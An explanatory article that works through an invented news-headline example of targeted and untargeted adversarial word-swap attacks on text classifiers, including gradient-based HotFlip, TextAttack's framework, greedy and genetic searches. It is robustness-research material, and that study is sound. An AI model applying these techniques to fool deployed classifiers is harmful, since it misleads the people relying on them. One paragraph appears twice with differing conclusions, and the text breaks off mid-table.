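# Targeted and untargeted adversarial word swaps in text models

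## What an adversarial word swap is

An adversarial word swap replaces one word in a text and leaves the rest unchanged, to test or mislead a text model. In an untargeted attack, the attacker looks for swaps that make the model predict any label other than the original one. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a label in advance and looks for swaps that make the model predict it.

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives a typical case. A sentiment classifier built on BERT, a language model from 2018, changed its label for a short line of praise for an actor to negative, with a probability of 100%, when "spotless" replaced "perfect". The two versions mean the same thing to a human reader.

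The reference label is the label an attack moves away from, and writers differ on which label that is. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the correct label in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, so an untargeted attack there must end in an incorrect class. For explaining why a model answered as it did, the model's original prediction is a more natural reference, whether or not it was correct. The two labels are the same whenever the original prediction was correct.

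Attacks of this kind are older than the neural networks they are now best known for fooling. According to NIST, two groups of researchers showed in 2004 that they could fool the linear classifiers in spam filters. Later work on images made the subject famous, but NIST notes that text is difficult in two ways of its own, because it is discrete and because the changed text has to respect the meaning of the original. An attacker can change every pixel of a photograph by an amount too small to see, but can't change a word such as "capital" by an arbitrarily small amount.

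### A text classifier, with a running example

A text classifier takes a text and returns one label from a fixed list. For example, a spam filter labels each message "spam" or "not spam". The model under test is the classifier whose prediction the attacker wants to change.

The model first converts each word into an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that it stores for every word in its vocabulary. Training tends to give similar embeddings to words that occur in similar contexts. Many models also store embeddings for pieces of words, so swapping one word may change more than one vector. The rest of the network combines the embeddings to compute one score per label, called a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The model predicts the label with the highest logit.

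Suppose a classifier gives the headline "Leaders clash in contest for the capital" one of four labels: World, Business, Sci/Tech or Sports. The headline and all the numbers used with it are invented, but the labels come from AG's News, a collection of news texts. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) changed a single letter in each of two World stories from that collection, which moved one to Business and the other to Sci/Tech. The example uses four labels because with only two, leaving one label means arriving at the other, so targeted and untargeted swaps would have the same goal.

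| Label | Logit | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 2.0 | 0.572 | 0.559 |
| Business | 1.3 | 0.284 | 1.259 |
| Sci/Tech | 0.4 | 0.115 | 2.159 |
| Sports | -1.0 | 0.028 | 3.559 |

The model's original prediction is World, which is also the label a person would most plausibly give the headline.

The probabilities come from the logits through a function with the name softmax, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, define for a label *k* with logit *z* as

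$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum makes the results add up to one. For the headline the four exponentials are 7.389, 3.669, 1.492 and 0.368, their sum is 12.918, and World gets 7.389 / 12.918 = 0.572. (The rounded probabilities in the table add up to 0.999.)

The loss of a label is minus the natural logarithm of its probability:

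$$L_k = -\log p_k$$

The loss is zero when the model gives the label a probability of one, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Training tries to reduce the loss of the correct label, while an untargeted attack can try to increase the loss of the reference label. The formula works for any label, correct or not, so a targeted attack can try to reduce the loss of Sports, which is 3.559. This is equivalent to increasing the probability of Sports.

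Three swaps are available in the example. Each changes some of the logits and leaves the others where they were.

| Swap | Change | World | Business | Sci/Tech | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Leaders → Executives | -1.0 | +0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | contest → match | -0.2 | 0 | 0 | +2.5 |
| C | capital → city | -0.6 | 0 | 0 | +0.4 |

Swap C alone lowers the World logit to 1.4 and raises the Sports logit to -0.6. Softmax then gives World 0.415, Business 0.376, Sci/Tech 0.153 and Sports 0.056, so the prediction is still World. Business has gained nine percentage points although its logit has not changed, because the probabilities must sum to 1 and World's has fallen. A swap can therefore bring a label closer to being predicted without adding any evidence for it.

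As a simplification, we assume that the logit changes from several swaps add up, so A and C together lower the World logit by 1.6. This holds exactly for a simple classifier that takes word counts as inputs and gives each word a fixed weight for each logit, like the kind introduced in Jurafsky and Martin's chapter. In a neural network, the effect of one swap generally depends on the other words in the sentence, so two swaps that each have little effect may have a large effect together, or cancel out.

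### What a gradient says about an input

A gradient gives, for each number that goes into a calculation, the rate at which the result would rise or fall if that number changed slightly. In training, as Jurafsky and Martin explain it, the result is the loss and the numbers are the model's weights, which the training procedure adjusts to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the input instead, to estimate which changes to the text would raise or lower the loss, and by how much.

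The last step of that calculation is easy to do by hand. With softmax and this loss, the slope for the logit of the label in question is its probability minus one, and the slope for every other logit is simply that label's probability. For the loss of World the slopes are therefore -0.428 for World, 0.284 for Business, 0.115 for Sci/Tech and 0.028 for Sports. Swap C lowers World by 0.6 and raises Sports by 0.4, so the gradient predicts that the loss will rise by

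(-0.6 × -0.428) + (0.4 × 0.028) = 0.268.

Running softmax again gives a true rise of 0.320, so the gradient's estimate is fair. The estimate for swap B is poor, since the gradient predicts a rise of 0.157 and the true rise is 0.395. Sports starts with such a low probability that its slope is almost flat, and the gradient at that point doesn't capture how the slope steepens as the probability rises. The gradient only describes changes very close to the original text, and a word swap moves the text further than that.

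A real attacker doesn't have a table of logit changes, so the calculation has to continue backwards through the network to the words. To do this, the attacker represents each word as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a one at the word's place and zeros everywhere else. The gradient then has a component for every vocabulary word at every position in the text. The new word's component minus the old word's is a first-order estimate of how much the swap would change the loss. HotFlip relies on this estimate, which doesn't require running the model on the changed text.

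Using the gradient is faster for the attacker. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out that the alternative is to run the model separately for every possible swap. With a seven-word headline and a vocabulary of 30,000, checking single swaps alone would take about 210,000 runs, while the gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Because the estimate for swap B was so far off, it makes sense to treat the result as a shortlist and run the model on the top candidates.

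### The four parts of an attack

TextAttack, by Morris and colleagues, is both a paper and a software framework. Its lasting contribution is probably its scheme for building each attack from a goal function, a set of constraints, a transformation and a search method.

The goal function decides from the model's output whether the attack has succeeded. Untargeted and targeted attacks differ in their goals. In TextAttack, the goal of an untargeted attack is to minimise the score of the correct label, and the goal of a targeted attack is to maximise the score of a chosen incorrect label. The goal function also returns a number for how close a candidate came to succeeding, which can be used to guide the search.

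A constraint is a condition that a changed text must meet to count as valid. Some of TextAttack's constraints concern grammar, such as requiring the new word to be the same part of speech as the old one. Others concern meaning and compare the embeddings of the two words or of the two whole sentences. Still others limit the share of words that may change. Every ready-made attack in the framework leaves stopwords (very common words such as "in" and "the") unchanged, so only four of the seven words in the headline can change.

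TextAttack calls the component that supplies possible swaps the "transformation". It might propose a word's nearest neighbours among the embeddings, synonyms from the lexical database WordNet, or a language model's guesses for a blank. The goal and the constraints don't affect which swaps it proposes, but filter them afterwards. In the running example, the possible swaps are A, B and C.

The search method picks the words to swap and their replacements. Three optional swaps allow only seven combinations, so an attack can try them all. But a text of twenty words with eight possible replacements for each word has 9^20 versions, about 12 billion billion, so practical methods examine only a small fraction of them and can miss a solution. They can still be slow. When Morris and colleagues tested their versions of published attacks, they cut the sample of long film reviews from 1,000 to 100 because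 some attacks needed more than four days for the full set.

The scheme is designed so that one part can be replaced while the rest stays the same. In principle, then, turning an untargeted attack into a targeted one requires changing only the goal function. I would not rely on this too heavily, because the search is guided by the goal function's score, so a new goal changes which swaps it tries.

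The scheme is designed so that one part can be replaced while the rest stay the same. Turning an untargeted attack into a targeted one therefore requires replacing only the goal function. This also changes which word swaps the search explores, because the search is guided by the goal function's score.

Few researchers had made the exchange when the framework came out. Of the 16 published attacks that Morris and colleagues rebuilt, they list only DeepWordBug with a targeted goal, and it edits characters. All the word-swapping attacks on classifiers in their inventory are untargeted. The inventory dates from 2020, but *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024), a competition entry, still uses its vocabulary, describing attacks by their goal functions and constraints.

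### Three levels of access

How an attacker can search for swaps also depends on how much access they have to the model. With full (white-box) access, the attacker can compute gradients. With score-based access, the attacker can submit texts and see the model's output probabilities. With decision-based access, the attacker can submit texts but sees only the top label.

Swap B shows how an attacker learns less as access to the model decreases. An attacker who wants Sports and has the gradient can estimate the effect of B, and of swapping in any other word in the vocabulary, before submitting anything. One who sees only probabilities must submit the changed headline to learn that Sports has risen from 0.028 to 0.286. One who sees only the top label submits the same headline and still gets World, so they can't tell B from a swap that brought them no closer to Sports. *Generating Natural Language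 Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) calls this the most challenging of the three settings.

The realistic level of access depends on who is attacking. *Learning to Attack* (2020) argues that gradient-based attacks hardly ever work in real-world situations because outsiders seldom have full access to the model. This is a fair objection to using white-box results to predict what outsiders will do. It applies much less to developers testing their own model or researchers trying to explain one, since both usually have the weights. NIST adds that the white-box case is worth studying because it tests a system against the worst possible adversary.

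The levels are also not fully separate, because an attacker without gradients can train a substitute model, compute gradients on it, and try the resulting texts on the model under test. NIST reports that such attacks often transfer, and cites work that attributes this to overlap between the decision boundaries different models learn for the same task.

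## The two goals defined exactly

Let $x$ be the original text, $x'$ a changed text that meets the constraints, and $f(x')$ the label to which the model gives the highest logit. Write $r$ for the reference label and $t$ for the target label. An untargeted attack succeeds if

$$f(x') \neq r$$

and a targeted attack succeeds if

$$f(x') = t, \quad \text{where } t \neq r.$$

The goal functions in the first version of TextAttack, by Morris and colleagues, are the same two tests, with the "original class" as the reference label. In the running example, the reference label is World and the target label is Sports.

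The targeted test is harder to pass. The untargeted test requires only that some other label have a higher logit than World, while the targeted test requires Sports to have a higher logit than all three other labels. Swap B raises the Sports logit to 1.5, above Business at 1.3 and Sci/Tech at 0.4, but World is still higher at 1.8.

With three optional swaps the headline has eight versions:

| Swaps made | World | Business | Sci/Tech | Sports | Top label |
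|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.572 | 0.284 | 0.115 | 0.028 | World |
| A | 0.300 | 0.495 | 0.165 | 0.041 | Business |
| B | 0.386 | 0.234 | 0.095 | 0.286 | World |
| C | 0.415 | 0.376 | 0.153 | 0.056 | World |
| A and B | 0.176 | 0.353 | 0.118 | 0.353 | Business and Sports tie |
| A and C | 0.186 | 0.559 | 0.186 | 0.068 | Business |
| B and C | 0.219 | 0.242 | 0.098 | 0.441 | Sports |
| A, B and C | 0.088 | 0.323 | 0.107 | 0.482 | Sports |

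Swap A alone is an untargeted success. Swap B alone fails both tests, but B and C together are a targeted success because C lowers World further and raises Sports a little more.

Some definitions also require a minimum margin. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) requires the target's score to exceed the highest other score by at least a constant, κ. If we apply this to the logits with κ = 0.5, B and C together still succeed, since Sports leads Business by 0.6. All three swaps together fail, although they give Sports a higher probability than B and C do, because A also raises Business's score and cuts the lead to 0.4. With κ = 0, the formula accepts ties, so A and B together would count as a success for both Business and Sports.

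### How the two kinds of success are related

Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, because if the top label is $t$, and $t$ differs from $r$, then the top label isn't $r$. The reverse doesn't hold. Swap A changes the headline's top label to Business, which is an untargeted success but not a targeted one for an attacker who wants Sports.

A text that leaves the reference label has to arrive at one of the others. The untargeted successes are therefore the union of the targeted successes over all the other labels:

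$$\{x' : f(x') \neq r\} = \bigcup_{t \neq r} \{x' : f(x') = t\}$$

The model no longer labels five of the seven changed headlines as World. It labels two as Business, two as Sports and none as Sci/Tech. The fifth is tied between Business and Sports, so its label depends on the model's tie-breaking rule.

The smallest untargeted change is also the smallest change in the union of targeted successes. Reaching Business takes one swap and reaching Sports takes two, so the smallest untargeted change is one swap. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes an untargeted attack on images as a "more efficient (and often less accurate)" substitute for attacking every target and keeping the closest result. Running one targeted attack per label can therefore serve as a stronger untargeted test.

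An attacker's goal can also fall between these two. *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* (2016) allows a set of acceptable target labels. In one example, the attacker wants a handwritten 1 to pass as either a 2 or a 7. As before, the attacker can solve one problem per acceptable label and take the best solution. The goal is targeted if the set contains one label, and untargeted if it contains every label except the reference label.

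If no permitted change can change the headline's label from World, no targeted attack can succeed. But a model that resists one target may still be vulnerable to another. Even if no combination of swaps produces Sci/Tech, one might produce Business. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) makes the same point about "targeted robustness", which covers particular labels and gives no guarantee for the rest.

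An untargeted attack may miss some of the labels that word swaps can reach. Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, analysed 19 image classifiers trained to resist attack and found that untargeted attacks pushed them towards only a limited number of the wrong classes. In the running example, an untargeted attack that tries single swaps first would stop at A and never reach Sports.

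Writers disagree about whether targeted or untargeted attacks are "stronger", partly because they use the word differently. Carlini and Wagner call untargeted attacks strictly less powerful because a success achieves less. *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples* (2021) calls them stronger because they reduce the model's accuracy more. In its tests on CIFAR10, a collection of small images in ten classes, an untargeted version of Carlini and Wagner's attack cut accuracy from 84.3% to below 9%, while a targeted version cut it by less than one percentage point. The difference in goals can't explain all of that gap. A targeted attack that succeeded on every image would have reduced accuracy to zero, since its targets are wrong labels, and Carlini and Wagner report a 100% success rate for their own targeted attacks. Nearly all the targeted attempts in the later test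 must have failed, probably because of how that attack ran.

### What changes when there are only two labels

With two labels, there is only one wrong label, so the targeted and untargeted goals coincide. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) introduced the separate terms "generic" and "specific" errors because "misclassified" can mean more than one thing when there are more than two classes.

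With two labels, the scores that guide the search are also the same. *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2021) defines the untargeted score as one minus the probability of the correct label, and the targeted score as the probability of a particular wrong label. These are equal when there is only one wrong label, so an experiment on a two-label task can't reveal a difference between the goals, however many texts it uses.

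With more than two labels, the untargeted score doesn't reliably predict even untargeted success. Suppose one change leaves World at 0.45 and raises Business to 0.50. Another cuts World to 0.30 and leaves the other labels at 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20. The second change has the better score, but only the first changes the prediction. With four labels, World is certain to lose first place only when its probability falls below 0.25. Sports is certain to win only above 0.5, though it may win with less, as it does at 0.441.

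### Three questions that "untargeted" can cover

People who ask how sensitive a model is to word swaps, with no particular label in mind, may be asking any of three things:

- **Worst case:** does any permitted change produce a different label?
- **Single swap:** how far do the probabilities move under one given swap?
- **Average:** how far do they move on average over the swaps that might occur?

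For the headline, the worst-case answer is yes, because of swap A. To answer the single-swap question we need a measure of movement. A simple one is half the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities, which equals the total probability that passes from some labels to others:

$$D(x, x') = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_k \left| p_k(x') - p_k(x) \right|$$

This gives 0.272 for A, 0.257 for B and 0.157 for C. A and B move almost the same amount of probability, but only A changes the prediction, because it moves most of the probability taken from World to a label that was already almost as probable. The unweighted average over the three swaps is 0.229.

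A successful attack gives information only about the worst case. If the attacker could also try another 97 single swaps that had no effect, A would succeed just as before, but the average movement would be 0.007.

We learn even less from a failed attack, unless the search covered every permitted text. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure. A few hundred or a few thousand random samples are often enough to estimate an average, but the worst case is hard to establish because it may depend on a single rare text.

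*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) lists "confidence reduction" as a separate attack goal from misclassification, and the tabular-data benchmark *TabAttackBench* (2025) still uses this distinction. Swaps B and C achieve only confidence reduction, since each lowers the model's confidence in World without changing the label. The 2015 paper also splits the targeted goal in two, according to whether the attacker may use any input that produces the target or has to start from a specific one. Word swaps belong to the second type because they always start from a given text.

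The average depends on which swaps count and how much weight each one gets. Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021), in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, took the weights from a language model. They started from a measure for functions of ones and minus ones, which counts the positions where a single flip would change the output. For text, they replaced the count with a variance. A language model generates plausible replacements for a word, a classifier scores each version, and the variance of the scores is the sensitivity at that position.

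Two of Hahn and colleagues' film-review examples show the effect, with scores running from -1 (negative) to +1 (positive). In "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", all ten proposed replacements for one adjective kept the score at +1, so the sensitivity was zero. In "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior", the proposed replacements for "funny" included "bleak" (-1), "accurate" (-0.2) and "honest" (+1), and the sensitivity was 0.58. The researchers note that "boring" would be unlikely to appear alongside "witty" and "seductive", so it hardly counts in the average, but an attacker can still use the word if the constraints allow it.

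Hahn and colleagues used variance to explain why some tasks are harder to learn than others, and it doesn't quite measure how far swaps move a prediction from the original. If the language model would almost never propose the original word, and every likely replacement produces the same new label with the same score, the variance is close to zero even though nearly every swap changes the prediction. For testing a particular prediction, the average distance from the original probabilities is a better measure.

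Hahn and colleagues also consider groups of words, because replacing a whole phrase can change a label even when replacing any one word in it can't. B and C behave this way in the running example, so even a full list of single-swap results would not show how to change the label to Sports.

### When the reference label and the correct label come apart

So far the model's original prediction has been correct. To deal with other cases, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, distinguish three tests that the literature had used for the same idea. Write $c(x)$ for the correct label of a text:

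| Test | Condition | What the new prediction has to differ from |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | $f(x') \neq f(x)$ | The model's original prediction |
| Corrupted instance | $f(x') \neq c(x)$ | The correct label of the original text |
| Error region | $f(x') \neq c(x')$ | The correct label of the changed text |

The three tests agree if the model classified the original text correctly and the change doesn't alter the correct label. Neither condition always holds. Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region test, the only one that guarantees that the model misclassifies the changed text.

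**The model was wrong to begin with.** Suppose the headline comes from a football report about the league's top two teams meeting in the capital. The correct label is then Sports, and the model's prediction of World is an error. If the reference label is the correct label, the untargeted attack has succeeded before anyone swaps a word. Carlini and Wagner note that with a classifier that is right 80% of the time, the easiest attack needs no change in 20% of cases. If the reference label is the model's original prediction, the attacker still has to find a swap. Swap A then counts as a success, although it only replaces one error with another.

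Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, avoid the problem by starting only from texts that the model gets right. This is sensible for testing robustness, but it would be a poor rule for explaining a model's errors, because it excludes every text the model gets wrong.

**The target can be the correct answer.** In the football case, B and C together produce Sports and so correct the error. In *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2020) call an input a "hypocritical example" if a small change to it has turned a wrong prediction into a correct one. They looked for such examples in images by lowering the loss of the correct label, much as an ordinary targeted attack lowers the loss of a wrong one. One image classifier trained with 90% noisy labels was 9.8% accurate on unchanged images and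 100% accurate on the altered ones. Someone who tampered with the test data could therefore get a useless model approved. At least one study of text genres has also aimed word swaps at the correct class.

A repair counts as an untargeted success if the reference label $r$ is the model's original prediction. If $r$ is the correct label, it is the same as the repair's target $t$, so every targeted success is an untargeted failure. The proof that targeted successes are a subset of untargeted ones therefore needs the condition $t \neq r$, which excludes this case.

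Business was already the runner-up to World, so swap A works both for an attacker who wants Business and for one who only wants to leave World. Because the result is identical, it doesn't show that choosing a target made any difference. *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?* (2017) illustrates the usual pattern with a classifier, where the untargeted attack moves a point to the closest class while the targeted attack moves it to a chosen class further away.

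With word swaps, a label's original probability only roughly indicates how easy it is to reach. Sci/Tech starts with four times the probability of Sports, but no permitted change reaches it. Carlini and Wagner deal with the choice of target by reporting results for a random wrong label, the easiest one and the hardest. For the headline, the easiest is Business, which takes one swap, and the hardest is Sci/Tech, which is impossible. An attack aimed at a random wrong label succeeds two times in three.

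**The swap changes the correct answer.** After B and C, the headline of the political story reads "Leaders clash in match for the city", and many readers would now call it Sports. The prediction has changed and differs from the original's correct label, so the attack passes the first two tests in the table. It fails the error-region test because the model's new answer is right. By the prediction-change test, even a perfect classifier would look vulnerable wherever a permitted swap altered the correct label.

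Requiring a swap to preserve meaning doesn't always preserve the correct label. Morris and colleagues give the example of a classifier that distinguishes Modern from Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" may keep a passage's meaning but change its correct label. The error-region test would catch such cases, but *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that researchers usually can't apply it because they have no labels for the changed inputs. For text, people would have to read and label the changed versions.

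## How the search for swaps differs between the two goals

An attacker who can't try every combination of swaps needs a way to judge swaps before any of them has succeeded. An untargeted search favors swaps that lower the model's score for the reference label, while a targeted search favors swaps that raise its score for the target label. How much the two searches differ depends on the number of labels and on how much of the model's output the attacker can see.

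### Estimating a swap from the gradient

HotFlip, the gradient attack by Ebrahimi and colleagues, treats a swap as a step in the space of one-hot vectors. Replacing word $a$ at position $i$ with word $b$ adds a vector $v$ with -1 at $a$'s place, +1 at $b$'s place and zeros everywhere else, including every other position in the text. For a small step, the change in the loss $L$ is roughly the gradient times the step:

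$$L(x+v) - L(x) \approx \nabla L(x) \cdot v = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}$$

The model uses a one-hot vector only to pick a row from its table of embeddings. If $e_w$ is the embedding of word $w$, and $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at position $i$, the component for $w$ is $e_w \cdot g_i$. The estimate is then

$$(e_b - e_a) \cdot g_i$$

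This form shows why one backward pass is enough. The pass works back from the loss to the input and yields $g_i$ for every position at once, and none of these vectors depends on $b$. The attacker can then estimate the effect of every possible swap by multiplying stored embeddings with the $g_i$, which takes little compute. Finding the exact losses would require a separate forward pass for each changed text, because the values inside the network change with the text.

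Ebrahimi and colleagues take the loss of the correct label and choose the swap with the largest estimated rise. For a targeted search, the attacker computes the gradient of the target label's loss instead, and chooses the swap with the largest estimated fall. In code, this means changing one label and one sign. For the headline, the two rules give:

| Swap | Estimated rise in World's loss | Exact rise | Estimated fall in Sports's loss | Exact fall |
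|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.485 | 0.645 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.157 | 0.395 | 2.54 | 2.31 |
| C | 0.268 | 0.320 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

The untargeted search starts with A and the targeted search starts with B. For the untargeted goal, the estimates rank C above B, although B actually raises the loss for World more. An attacker who checked only the top two candidates with real forward passes would therefore not test B.

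All three rises in loss are larger than estimated, and all three falls are smaller, because the loss is a convex function of the logits (it curves upwards) and a straight-line estimate never lies above it. The gradient therefore underestimates how much untargeted swaps raise the loss and overestimates how much targeted swaps lower it. In a real network, the logits are also a nonlinear function of the embeddings, so the estimate can be too high or too low.

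### Why the rankings agree with two labels and part with three

Let $\Delta z_k$ be the change a swap makes to the logit of label $k$, and let $\overline{\Delta z} = \sum_k p_k \Delta z_k$ be the average change, weighted by the model's current probabilities. The slopes from the first section then give

$$\text{estimated rise in } L_r = \overline{\Delta z} - \Delta z_r$$

$$\text{estimated fall in } L_t = \Delta z_t - \overline{\Delta z}$$

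The untargeted rule favours swaps for which the change in the reference logit is below the average change, and the targeted rule favours swaps for which the change in the target logit is above it.

With only two labels, $p_r + p_t = 1$, and the formulas reduce to

$$p_t(\Delta z_t - \Delta z_r) \quad \text{and} \quad p_r(\Delta z_t - \Delta z_r)$$

With only two labels, the targeted and untargeted scores are both positive multiples of the change in the gap between the two logits, so they rank all swaps identically. If the classifier had only the labels World and Sports, swap B would narrow the gap by 2.7, and A and C by 1.0 each. Either rule would put B first and leave A and C tied. The exact losses also give the same ranking, since each depends only on the gap.

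With a third label, the two goals can require different swaps, because a swap can move support from the reference label to a label other than the target. Swap A lowers World by a full point and raises Business, which is ideal for moving the prediction away from World but does little to move it toward Sports.

The difference grows over several steps. After making swap B, the attacker who wants Sports computes a new gradient and finds an estimated fall of 0.52 for C and 0.34 for A. The attacker adds C, the model predicts Sports, and the search ends with two swaps. If the attacker had instead followed the untargeted ranking until Sports appeared, the search would have made swaps A, C and B in that order and needed all three.

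### Several swaps at once: beam search

A greedy search makes the swap that looks best, keeps it, and repeats. Beam search keeps several partly changed texts at each step. Ebrahimi and colleagues score a sequence of changes by adding up the estimates for each change, computed on the text as it stands at that step. For B followed by C, the score is 2.54 + 0.52 = 3.06, while the true total fall is 2.74.

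With a beam of width $b$ and at most $r$ changes, this takes on the order of $br$ forward passes and as many backward passes. An exact search over a text of length $L$ with vocabulary $V$ needs on the order of $brL|V|$ forward passes. For a seven-word headline, a vocabulary of 30,000 words, a beam of ten and two swaps, the first method takes roughly 20 forward and 20 backward passes, while the exact search takes 4.2 million forward passes. These counts are the same for a targeted search.

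In the HotFlip experiments on AG's News, which changed characters and not words, beam search fooled the classifier on more than 90% of texts even when the wrong label had to reach a confidence of 0.9. Greedy search did worse, especially at high confidence. For training on attacked texts, where speed mattered more, Ebrahimi and colleagues applied the top-ranked changes all at once after a single backward pass. This takes even less computation, but it ignores how the changes affect one another. I expect it to work poorly for targeted search, since a distant target often needs swaps that work together.

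### The loop in AllenNLP

AllenNLP, an open-source library for language models, includes a word-level version of HotFlip that handles both goals. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on the text and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each word's embedding.
2. Pick the position where this gradient is longest (has the largest L2 norm), skipping punctuation, padding, control markers and any position already changed.
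3. Replace the word there with the one that has the best first-order estimate.
4. Run the model on the new text. Stop if the goal is met, and otherwise return to step 1.

The goal of an untargeted attack in the library is to change the prediction to anything else, while a targeted attack aims for a chosen value. The library's documentation gives the example of an attacker who wants to change a fill-in-the-blank model's answer to "she". The library doesn't require every attack to accept a target, since some attacks make no sense with one. Input reduction, another of its attacks, deletes as many words as possible *without* changing the prediction, so there is no new label to target.

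AllenNLP's loop first picks the position with the longest gradient and then looks for a replacement there, while Ebrahimi and colleagues, in the original paper, maximise over positions and replacements together. A long gradient means that the loss would change quickly if the embedding moved in the best direction, but there may be no word in that direction. Suppose the gradient is (3, 0) at one position, and the best available replacement there moves the embedding by (0.1, 1). The estimated change is 0.3. At another position the gradient is only (0, 1), but a replacement moves the embedding by (0, 1), for an estimated change of 1. The loop picks the first position because its gradient is longer, and so gets the smaller estimated change.

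The goal can also affect which positions the loop changes. With two labels, the gradients of the two losses differ only by a negative factor that is the same at every position, so the loop picks the same words to change for either goal. With more than two labels, it may pick different words. The loop never changes a position twice, so it can't undo a swap that later hinders the attack.

Other libraries use the name HotFlip for different searches. TextAttack's version uses a beam width of ten, changes at most two words and offers only the untargeted goal. OpenAttack's version doesn't use a gradient. It goes through the words in order, tries each substitute, and returns the first text that passes the goal's test. The same loop therefore works for both goals, but choosing a target doesn't change the order in which it tries swaps.

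OpenAttack's code also edits the list of words in place, so the last substitute tried at one position stays there when the loop moves on. If the goal were untargeted, it would try A on the headline and stop. If the target were Sports, it would keep A, add B, reach the tie with Business, and then probably need C as well. A researcher who reports "HotFlip" results should say which of these searches produced them.

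### Greedy search with probabilities

An attacker who sees probabilities but no gradients has to run the model on each candidate. In return, the ranking is exact. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks*, describe a method of this kind, BU-SPO, and set out what has to change for a target. In their untargeted search, the score of a candidate text $x'$ is the fall in the probability of the correct label:

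$$I_{\text{untargeted}} = p_r(x) - p_r(x')$$

In the targeted search it is the rise in the probability of the target:

$$I_{\text{targeted}} = p_t(x') - p_t(x)$$

For the headline, swap A lowers the probability of World by 0.272, B by 0.186 and C by 0.157. Swap B raises the probability of Sports by 0.257, C by 0.028 and A by 0.012. Both orders match those given by the exact losses, because a label's loss depends only on its probability.

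BU-SPO works in two stages. In the first, the attacker scores every substitute for every word and keeps the best one for each. If two neighbouring words form a phrase that has its own synonym, such as "high school", the method replaces the pair as a unit. In the second stage, the attacker tries each of these best substitutes alone. If none succeeds, the attacker keeps the highest-scoring one, tries it with each of the others in turn, and continues adding substitutes this way up to a limit of 20 replacements. For a typical AG's News text of 38 words, the second stage can take up to 570 runs of the model.

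This is still a greedy search, but the ranking isn't fixed at the start. Yang and colleagues point out that replacing the two highest-ranked words may fail where replacing the first and third succeeds. They compared their search with PWWS, an older attack that ranks all the words once, using the same source of synonyms and the same limit of 20. In untargeted attacks on a convolutional news classifier, their search replaced 4.82 words on average and PWWS replaced 6.03.

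Yang and colleagues change both the success test and the scores to target a label. The scores matter in the first stage as well as the second. Suppose "contest" could also become "bidding", which would lower the World logit by 0.9 and raise the Business logit by 0.3. This would cut World's probability by 0.266, more than "match" does, so an attacker using the untargeted score would keep "bidding" and discard "match". No combination of the remaining swaps produces Sports, so an attacker who changed only the success test would wrongly conclude that Sports was unreachable.

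The third change concerns names. When a word names a person, place or organisation, BU-SPO adds another name of the same type to the list of substitutes. In an untargeted attack, the added name is the most frequent one that doesn't occur in texts of the correct class. In a targeted attack, it is the most frequent one in texts of the target class. The goal therefore affects which swaps BU-SPO proposes, whereas TextAttack's scheme keeps the goal separate from the component that proposes swaps.

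### Genetic and swarm search

A greedy search can go wrong when swaps interact, because one swap can weaken another that would have worked well by itself. Liu and colleagues give the example of a film review containing the line "arguably the year's silliest movie". Replacing "silliest" with "weirdest" raised their untargeted score from 0.0041 to 0.0322. Replacing "arguably" with "probably" instead lowered it to 0.0020, and making both swaps raised it only to 0.0044.

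Population-based methods deal with this by working on many changed texts at once. In a genetic algorithm, the attacker scores every text in the population, prefers the better ones as parents, combines their word choices and adds random swaps. A text with B and another with C can produce one with both. In particle swarm optimisation, each text takes on some of the words from the best versions found so far.

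Only the score has to change to make the search targeted. The two scores that Liu and colleagues use rank the single swaps in the headline in the same order as BU-SPO's scores. So the population in an untargeted search will tend to fill with texts that contain A, while the population in a search targeting Sports will tend to fill with texts that contain B.

HydraText, Liu and colleagues' method, also counts the changed words. It starts from the original text and can add a swap, undo one, or exchange one substitute for another. It keeps at most one text for each number of swaps, so a promising text with few changes can stay in the search even if a heavily changed one scores higher. Once a text meets the goal, HydraText fixes its score at the maximum, and further search can only improve it by using fewer swaps or staying closer in meaning.

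Liu and colleagues also counted how often each method ran the model. The figures below are averages for a BERT model on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs that the model labels as entailment, contradiction or neutral. TextFooler is a greedy attack, like PWWS. GADe is the genetic attack from *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*.

| Method | What the attacker sees | Runs, untargeted | Runs, targeted |
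|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | Probabilities | 17 | 18 |
| TextFooler | Probabilities | 69 | 120 |
| HydraText | Probabilities | 125 | 244 |
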